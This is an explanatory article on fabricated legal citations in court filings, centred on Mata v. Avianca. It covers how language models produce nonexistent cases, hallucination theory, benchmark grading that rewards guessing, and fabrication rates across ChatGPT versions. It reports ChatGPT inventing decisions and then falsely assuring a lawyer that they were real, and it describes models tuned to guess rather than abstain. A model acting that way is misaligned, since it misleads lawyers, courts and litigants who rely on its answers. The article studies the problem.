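# Fabricated legal citations across hundreds of unrelated law firms: is the language model the cause?

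## Mata v. Avianca and the question it raised

Fabricated legal citations are references in court filings to decisions or other legal authorities that do not exist, or whose names and reference numbers do not belong together. People occasionally made them up before artificial intelligence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions one that a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with in 2009, and describes them as rare until lawyers and litigants began to draft with language models. *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's suit over an injured knee, made the problem famous. In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

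ChatGPT is a chat program that runs on a language model. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it generates text by repeating that prediction. Unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a document collection, it works "closed-book", relying only on its training. False content presented as fact is called hallucination, which includes both invented cases and real cases wrongly described.

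### What a citation is for, and who checks it

In common-law countries, the United States and England among them, past court decisions are part of the law. A court generally has to follow the earlier rulings of the courts above it, and it gives some weight to what other courts have decided. So a lawyer who wants a judge to accept a disputed point goes looking for a decision in which a court has already accepted it, and cites that decision so that the judge can find it and read it. The brief in *Mata* led with this one:

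*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The two names are the parties to the case. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts; 925 is the volume and 1339 is the page where the decision should start. The brackets contain the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Lawyers often add a second number, called a pincite, for the exact page that supports their point. A decision that was not printed in a volume has a database number instead, as in 2019 WL 4639462, where WL stands for Westlaw, a subscription research service.

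Anyone with access to the volumes or a database can look up a citation. The page cited for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, exists, but it is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that begins on page 1291.

Verification means opening the cited authority in a reliable source and confirming that it exists and supports the point. Whoever files a court document is responsible for doing this. Liu and colleagues note that when filers skip it, the work falls to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. Courts agree that these people are badly placed to do it.

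In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from a court paper certifies that they believe its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. They also certify that they formed this belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule binds people who represent themselves (pro se litigants) as well as attorneys. An incorrect statement of law does not by itself violate the rule.

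In *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said that a reasonable inquiry requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reprinted the passage. But Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

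A lawyer who breaks the rule risks a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case. It may be a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine, payment of the other side's legal fees or a referral to the disciplinary authorities, and Rule 11 limits it to what deterrence requires. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. If the judge raises the matter instead, the judge first issues an order to show cause, which requires the person to explain why the court should not impose a sanction.

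### The brief, the excerpts and the penalty

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He first sued in 2020, while Avianca was in bankruptcy and protected from lawsuits by an automatic stay. He sued again in a New York state court in February 2022, and Avianca moved the case to federal court because a treaty, the Montreal Convention, governs injuries on international flights. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the treaty's two-year time limit had expired. Mata's lawyers responded that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

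Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened in *Mata v. Avianca* in his sanctions opinion of 22 June 2023. Steven Schwartz had handled the case from the start but could not practise in the federal court hearing it, so his colleague Peter LoDuca put his name on the papers while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, practised mainly in state courts. It had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz could not find what he needed on Fastcase. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

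Schwartz's chat history is in the court record. He first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy tolled (paused) the time limit. It replied with some general law on the treaty and on bankruptcy, a caution that the answer depended on the country where the suit was brought, and a conclusion in Mata's favour, but no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Each request presupposed that such decisions existed, and ChatGPT produced descriptions of decisions to match. He never had a full opinion to read, and he cited and quoted from the excerpts ChatGPT gave him.

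LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had opened none of the cases and, as far as the record shows, had not asked Schwartz how he found them. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted his work.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, seven of which they listed, and that the few they could find did not support the points in the brief. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. He later testified that he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

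The lawyers' conduct went beyond careless research when LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one on vacation. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, attributed to an unnamed "online database". ChatGPT had invented six of them. The text of *Varghese* began as a suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turned into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. One of the three judges on its supposed panel sat on a different appeals court. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and anyone who had read the opening passages would have had reason to doubt the decision.

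Castel (2023) issued the order to show cause in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on 4 May. He called the circumstance "unprecedented" and explained that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had confirmed, at his request, that no party named Varghese had appeared there since at least 2010 and that the docket number on the opinion belonged to another case. On 25 May, Schwartz became the first person on Mata's side to admit that the cases came from ChatGPT.

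With the admission, he filed phone screenshots of a further exchange in which he had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the decisions were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis. It generated these answers by the same process as the cases.

The timing of those questions matters, and Schwartz gave two accounts of it. His May affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the filings, which would mean the chatbot had reassured him before he filed. In June he declared that he had asked only after the order to show cause, when he already suspected the answer. Castel did not determine the date. He counted the shifting story as evidence of bad faith, along with Schwartz's testimony that he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and cited it anyway.

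Castel had to find bad faith to impose sanctions, because the Second Circuit requires it when a judge raises sanctions without a request from the opponent. He wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would not have met that standard. He based his finding against Schwartz on the lawyer's silence and misleading statements. He found that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without any inquiry. He imposed the $5,000 penalty jointly on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to send the opinion to Mata and to every real judge named as the author of an invented decision. In a separate ruling that day, he dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

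So the penalty is a poor measure of how severely a court would punish a fabricated citation alone. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" had the lawyers admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or his April orders. He saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, provided that lawyers kept to their gatekeeping role under Rule 11. In November 2025, a judge of the same court, the Southern District of New York, issued a rule that likewise lets filers use ChatGPT but requires them to certify that they have verified every source they cite.

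Even the lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm hired to defend them listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities of their first brief, and had to correct it.

### Three ways a citation can be wrong

The invented *Varghese* opinion cited other cases in its turn, and these show most of what can go wrong.

*Varghese* is a plainly fabricated citation because no such case exists. A less obvious example is *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the fake *Varghese* opinion cited as 516 F.3d 1237. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, on a different question, but it appears at 516 U.S. 217. The decision at 516 F.3d 1237 is about the Miccosukee Tribe. This citation also counts as fabricated because it pairs a real case name with the location of a different case. Castel's May order contains an ordinary error. It gives the name of the case actually found at the *Varghese* citation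 as *A.D. v. Azar*, where his June opinion has *J.D.*, but a reader who follows the reference still finds the right decision.

A false quotation attributes words to a real opinion that does not contain them. *Varghese* quoted the Supreme Court in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the quoted language is not in that decision. In a later filing that Liu and colleagues describe, a plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' inherent power to sanction bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*. *Chambers* is a real Supreme Court decision on that power, but it does not contain the sentence.

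A misrepresented citation refers to a real authority but misstates its content. Strictly, a false quotation is one form of this, but it helps to keep the two separate. *Varghese* cited *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy stays, but *Rimstat* is about Rule 11 sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay.

Different checks catch different kinds of error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, recommends a free lookup tool for catching cases that do not exist, but says that catching real cases that do not support the point requires a careful read. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 recorded errors and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations.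 Those percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed, and a nonexistent case is much easier to notice than a misrepresented one.

### The same failure in firms with no connection

*Mata* drew wide publicity. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) recalled guessing in 2023 that the story would spread far enough to warn other lawyers off the same mistake, and called that guess naive. The law professor Eugene Volokh had seen 13 such cases by the end of January 2024, according to Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases*. By November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged 2,334 cases from dozens of countries in his public database, Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. By Hicks's count, more than 800 of them involved licensed lawyers.

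These lawyers work in different cities and fields of law, for mostly unrelated firms. Is the cause the language model, something within each firm, or something the firms share?

*Mata* has evidence for each of these answers. ChatGPT made up *Varghese*, and without ChatGPT Schwartz would have had no such case to file, which points to the model. Yet the firm had left a lawyer without proper access to federal cases, and the colleague who signed for him read the brief for grammar. Castel put the responsibility there, and the title of the Language Log post suggests the same. But signing on trust and economising on research subscriptions are hardly unique to one New York firm, and if they are common in the profession, the same accident could happen at unrelated firms. Time pressure is another possible shared cause, though a weak one here, since Schwartz had requested and received an extra month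 to answer Avianca's motion.

One case cannot separate these explanations, because all the possible causes were present in *Mata*, but hundreds of cases might. When the same event occurs in places that do not influence each other, it makes sense to look for a common cause, and the language model is the obvious candidate. It is also the newest factor, which makes it easy to overlook whatever else those firms already had in common.

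## How a language model produces a case that does not exist

A language model can be the common cause only if it invents cases for any user who makes an ordinary request, even at a well-run firm. The way models generate text makes this likely.

### One citation, token by token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the program picks one. A setting called temperature governs how often the program picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four language models questions about US court decisions, mostly at temperature zero, and still got many false answers, so randomness is not the root cause.

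The court record in *Mata* does not include ChatGPT's probabilities, so this account of how it produced *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) is a reconstruction. Schwartz's conversation already contained an airline, an international flight, a bankruptcy and a request for cases. The natural continuation is a case name, which in this kind of dispute means a passenger's surname, "v." and an airline. Hundreds of surnames would fit, none much more likely than the others, and the model produces one of them.

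After the case name, a citation gives the volume, reporter, page, court and year. American legal writing repeats this order so often that a model learns it almost perfectly. The model can also learn that "F.3d" goes with federal appeals courts and that volume 925 goes with 2019, because reporters print decisions roughly in date order. But the link between a case and its page number is arbitrary. Nothing about a passenger called Varghese makes page 1339 a better fit than page 600, so a model can learn the page only from text that contains both the case and the page number.

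For a famous decision, the training text pairs the case name with its citation thousands of times, and the correct digits get nearly all the probability. A decision that does not exist has no correct digits, so the probability spreads thinly over many page numbers, and the program picks one anyway. The result looks the same as a citation the model has reproduced correctly, because the output shows only the chosen tokens and not how probable they were. The model is also unlikely to stop halfway. Once the text contains "925 F.3d", a number is a far more probable continuation than an admission that the case is imaginary, because lawyers almost never write such an admission in the middle of a citation.

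The same process can produce wrong citations to real cases. *Zicherman* appeared under its real name but with another decision's location, apparently because the training text contained the name often enough for the model to reproduce it, but not the numbers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), a test of models' ability to supply citations, illustrates its scoring rule with a smaller error. It counts 231 Ariz. 150 as wrong if the case is at 231 Ariz. 145. Only the page number is wrong in that example, and no pattern determines it.

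### Facts that appear once

Page numbers are one instance of a more general problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training produces errors even when the training data contain none. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

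Their argument compares generating text with judging it. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and write $|V|$ and $|E|$ for the number in each set. Then set up a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can do this job: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and label it an error otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the fraction of labels that come out wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"), and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Then

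$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Labels can go wrong in two ways. Some errors may be above the threshold, which means the model will write each of them with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Or some valid texts may be below the threshold. The training distribution gives those texts a certain total probability, and a calibrated model must give about the same total to all texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

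Here, "calibrated" means only that $\delta$ is small. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to match a large body of text. If $\delta$ were not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities alone would improve its score on the training objective, so training would not have finished.

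So whatever makes a fact hard to classify makes it hard to generate. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, labelling claims about it is close to flipping a coin, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is near one half and the bound on the error rate approaches 1.

To get a number from this, Kalai and colleagues turn to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question $c$ has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data either give that answer or say "I don't know", and both count as valid. All the other possible answers are errors, $E_c$. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Under these conditions, whatever the training algorithm, the following holds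 with probability at least 99% over the random answers and the training examples:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta .$$

If each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays and 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so the error rate is at least about 18%, less $\delta$. The theorem also shows that, again with 99% probability, some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model whose error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr} - \mathrm{sr}/(\max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13/\sqrt{N}$, which is 20.1% in this example. For large $N$, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve. With the same singleton rate but only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

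The model may well get the singletons right. They matter because they indicate how much the data left out. The share of a sample that appears exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear once, about a fifth of further questions from the same source will concern birthdays that are not in the examples.

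Case law is lopsided in the same way, with a few decisions cited very often and a great many hardly cited at all. Dahl and colleagues found a matching pattern of errors in the four models they tested, all from 2023. Three of them gave false answers much less often about Supreme Court cases above roughly the 90th percentile for prominence. All four did worse on appeals court decisions than on Supreme Court ones, and worst on trial court decisions. But among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. How often a case appears in the training data probably explains much of the pattern, but not all of it.

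### What the theorem leaves open

The 20% in the example does not predict the error rate in legal briefs. The theorem's error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each appears in the training data, but a lawyer who needs support for a disputed point is usually asking about something rare. The theorem also counts an answer as one error whether it contains one false citation or ten.

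Its assumptions are unrealistic, and correcting them could raise or lower the expected number of errors. Citations are not uniformly random, because the year narrows down the volume, though it doesn't help much with the page. Any such pattern lowers the number of unavoidable errors. Kalai and colleagues also assume clean training data and a single way to write each fact, and they expect more errors where those assumptions fail.

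A bigger dispute is over whether hallucination is inevitable. Dahl and colleagues argued that it is, relying partly on an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. In that paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their trivial counterexample is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense above, so $\delta$ is large and the bound does not apply to it.

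The reply is correct, but it limits what the theorem can explain about *Mata*, because ChatGPT is not a base model. Developers put chat models through a second stage, post-training, which often aims to reduce hallucination. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated before that stage and less so after it. Nothing in the mathematics prevents post-training from teaching a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that no suitable authority exists. The theorem therefore explains where the guesses come from, but another explanation is needed for why they persist after post-training.

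### Why the guess survives

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how they are graded. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. As in an exam without negative marking, any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who tune a model for a high score train it to guess.

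Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and abstention is clearly better. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for that threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

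*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contained a hallucination.

This is a good argument about incentives, but it isn't an experiment. We can't tell from the tally of benchmarks how far any developer's training choices followed them, and some developers have encouraged their models to refuse. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 says it added training examples that encourage refusals because they made the models more factual. Kalai and colleagues would answer that a model improved in this way does worse on nearly every leaderboard. That is plausible, and it fits the results of a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. When the 21 models they tested failed, almost all of them usually named a wrong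 authority rather than abstaining. But the prompts told the models to list citations directly, which does little to encourage abstention.

A model tuned for tests with no penalty for wrong answers is poorly matched to legal work, whatever the size of the mismatch. A lawyer who wants to be 99% sure of a citation is in effect deducting 99 points for each fake and awarding one point for each real case. Every firm that licenses the model gets the same tuning.

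### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

When a model guesses, its internal activity might still contain a sign that it is guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

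They first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then found components, mostly in the middle layers of the network, that were active on one group and not on the other. One component responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

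These components help cause the behaviour. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component while asking 100 questions about unknown names, and the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that component's direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped steeply. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the model normally declined to answer, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" component. The "unknown" component seems to work partly by weakening the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

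Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, has a related mechanism. By default, any question in chat format activates a group of components that lead to an apology and a refusal, and components for familiar names switch that group off. When asked which sport the obscure name Michael Batkin plays, the model replies with an apology that it has no record of him. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper that he did not write. His name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model has no correct title to give. Weakening the "familiar" components eventually brings the refusal back. These components are only part of the mechanism, since some interventions had to be unnaturally strong to have an effect, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" components was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael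 Jordan.

The Karpathy error is the closest parallel to a fabricated case, although none of these experiments used court decisions. A user who asks for case law typically gives no case name, so the request contains no unfamiliar name to trigger a refusal. Everything in Schwartz's request was familiar, and "Varghese" entered the conversation only when ChatGPT generated it, after it had begun to answer. The mechanism in these models probably also operates on legal questions, though this is unproven. If it does, it protects a lawyer who asks about an obscure case by name much better than one who asks for a case on an obscure point of law.

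### Requests for authority that does not exist

Judges have noticed a version of this. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers over briefs in which it counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. In a footnote to *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), Judge Bush wrote that hallucinations are more likely when there are "little to no existing authorities available" for what the user wants, for example when a lawyer asks an AI tool for a citation to back an unsupported principle of law. He was quoting a California appeals court, which was quoting a bankruptcy court in South Carolina, and none of the three courts was reporting a measurement.

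When a well-known decision supports a legal point, its name and citation numbers have a high probability, so the model tends to produce them. When no decision supports the point, the correct response is to say so, but this is hard to learn from text because lawyers seldom publish searches that found nothing. Briefs normally state a proposition and then cite a case for it, so after a proposition and a request for support, a case citation is by far the most typical continuation, whether or not a supporting case exists. In the terms used by Kalai and colleagues, when no such case exists, abstention is the only valid answer and every specific citation is an error.

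Models also tend to answer as if a question's premises were true. Dahl and colleagues asked four models about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions that it has never overruled. The models frequently supplied the requested details. Llama 2 was the exception, but it often rejected the false premise by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist. Schwartz's request for more cases similarly assumed that there were more to find.

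The software can then abstain, as the models in the name experiments often did, or attach a real case to the false proposition. A law firm's summary of *Whiting* on Mondaq therefore goes too far in saying that it has "no other option but to make up a cite". One of the *Whiting* briefs cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the claim that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court pointed out that *Alvarez* says the opposite. It is unknown whether software produced that error, because the two lawyers refused to tell the court whether they had used AI.

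An argument supported by a fake citation may still have merit. A model may generate a sound rule of law but the wrong volume and page for it, because the rule appears much more often in the training text than the citation does. Bush raised the possibility that fake cases could be evidence of a baseless appeal, but declined to draw that conclusion in *Whiting* because some genuine case law might have supported the lawyers' side.

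### Asking the model to confirm its own citation

How much was ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that *Varghese* was real worth?

If a lawyer asks a language model whether a case is real, a "yes" is weak evidence when the model also says yes to most fabricated cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model confirms 95% of real cases and 90% of fabricated ones. A lawyer who thought a citation had a 50% chance of being real should raise that to only about 51% after a "yes". A "no" would be stronger evidence, raising the chance that the case is fake from 50% to about 67%.

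When asked whether they recognized something, the models that researchers have tested tended to give a "yes" even when they lacked the knowledge to support it. Dahl and colleagues found that their models tended to confirm the existence of any case they were asked about, which raised their scores on a test that contained only real cases. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and it tended to answer "yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. A confident tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. All four models in the legal study were overconfident, and GPT-4, which made the fewest errors, was more overconfident than two of the weaker models.

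There is evidence, however, that models contain some usable information about their own errors. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at checking citations than at supplying them. No model scored above 7 out of 100 when it had to recover an opinion's citations from memory, while scores for spotting and correcting errors ran from about 40 to 96. This is what one would expect if generating valid text is harder than classifying it. Ferrando and colleagues also found a component in a small Gemma chat model whose activity, before the answer began, separated correct answers from wrong ones moderately well. Given one of each, it would rank them properly about 73% of the time. Such information is hard to get by asking the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation,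 so the researchers planted known concepts in a model's internal activity to test whether its reports about itself were accurate. In some scenarios they were.

Asking in the same conversation makes the answer even less reliable, because the model continues from text that already includes the invented case. Repeating the original question in fresh conversations is a better test. Invented details tend to change between attempts, as Kalai's birthday did, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. But agreement does not show that an answer is true. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 what had happened to Supreme Court cases after the decision, it tended to give the same answer each time, that the litigation had ended there. This was wrong for the many cases that the Court had sent back to a lower court.

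## How often models fabricate citations when tested

Published error rates for language models on legal questions range from about 1% to 88%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as an error.

The highest figures come from the earliest large study, in which Dahl and colleagues asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases, using 5,000 cases from each level of the courts. The questions ranged from which court had decided a case to what its central holding was. On the questions that the researchers could check against existing records, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

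Both figures pool nine tasks, one of which asked for the citation of a named case, so neither is a rate of fabricated citations. Naming the wrong judge counted as much as giving the wrong citation. The sample was also hard because it spread the cases evenly over the years and so included many old decisions that few lawyers would cite today. On Supreme Court cases, the models did worst with the oldest and the newest. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence of how little case law the chatbots of 2023 knew.

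### Eight versions of ChatGPT, one set of prompts

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes much closer to what goes wrong in court. They collected filings that contained AI-fabricated citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They then gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each version had once been the default for free users of the ChatGPT website, so people without a lawyer, and many lawyers too, were likely to be using them.

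One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees. It describes her finances and arguments and includes an instruction to cite relevant cases.

The eight models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked them all up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as an error only if it was fabricated, which included pairing a real case name with another case's reference number. They marked a citation to a real case as correct even if the case did not support the point it was cited for.

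Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%, more than five times the GPT-4o rate. The decline through GPT-4o fits the common prediction that better models would make the problem go away, but the later increase does not.

Liu and colleagues put the probability of so large a rise occurring by chance at about one in a thousand. They compared GPT-5.1 with the best earlier release, which makes a rise easier to find because the lowest of several measured rates is probably a little low by chance. But the probability stays below 1% even when multiplied by seven to account for the seven earlier versions.

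The prompts are a bigger worry. The two that Liu and colleagues print as examples concern the same plaintiff and the same objection, but in one she co-owns her home and in the other she owns no property. At least some of the 92 prompts are therefore variations on a single filing, so the set provides less evidence than 92 separate disputes would. All the prompts come from filings in which an AI tool had already failed, perhaps because there was little law on the point, so the fabrication rates could be higher than in ordinary legal work. This matters less for comparing versions, since each received the same prompts.

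The newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The experiment doesn't establish why the fabrication rate later rose. Models know obscure cases less well, but obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of all and had the lowest fabrication rate.

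### The risk for a whole brief

A single fabricated citation is enough to get a lawyer into trouble, so the risk per brief matters more than the rate per citation. If each citation has a probability $p$ of being fabricated, independently of the others, then a brief with $n$ citations contains at least one fake with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

At a fabrication rate of 1.23% per citation, GPT-4o has a 22% chance of fabricating at least one of 20 citations, assuming errors are independent. For GPT-5.1, whose rate is 6.57%, the chance is 74%. Twenty is a modest number, since the 323 federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021 that Liu and colleagues also collected averaged about 87 distinct citations each.

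| Share of citations fabricated | 10 citations | 20 citations | 87 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 12% | 22% | 66% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 94% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

Errors within a brief are probably not independent, though, because all its citations come from the same model, the same prompt and usually the same area of law. The model may get every citation right when the law is well settled but invent several when hardly any cases support the argument.

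Clustering of this kind lowers the share of briefs affected. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of citations are fake in the fifth of briefs that concern questions with little case law, and 0.7% are fake in all other briefs. The overall rate is still about 6.6%, but the share of 20-citation briefs with at least one fake falls from 74% to about 30%. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as upper limits. The affected briefs will also contain more fakes each. *Mata*, with its six invented decisions, fits this pattern, although a brief with six fakes is also more likely to be caught than one with a single fake.

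### Recalling the cases behind a real opinion

In the drafting experiment, the models chose which cases to cite. Chen and colleagues instead tested whether 21 closed-book models could name the decisions that a court had cited. They built their benchmark, LegalCiteBench, from 1,000 recent US court opinions, turning each into questions that a lawyer might ask. One question is about a passenger in New Jersey whom prosecutors charged after the police searched a car without a warrant, and its answer key has more than a dozen citations.

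The score is F1 multiplied by 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, and recall, the share of the list that the model named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8. Size helped only a little. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 3.8, and the version with 8 billion scored 1.5. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, also scored 3.8.

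These scores are very low, but they measure overlap with the court's citations, not fabrication. Suppose a model names ten real and relevant decisions, two of which are among the twenty that the court cited. Its precision is 20% and its recall 10%, which gives a score of 13. Chen and colleagues would count this answer as a failure, because it scores below their cut-off of 40, and as misleading, because it names specific cases. Depending on the model, between 89% and 99.8% of failed answers were misleading in this sense. Those percentages are not fabrication rates, because an answer can count as misleading even if every case it names is real.

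The marking is strict in other ways too. The answer key for a question about a New Hampshire drug case lists a Supreme Court decision as 135 S. Ct. 1609. The same decision also appears at 575 U.S. 348, but an answer with only the second citation would be wrong under the matching rule. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and potentially relevant ones, but they do not report how many fell into each group.

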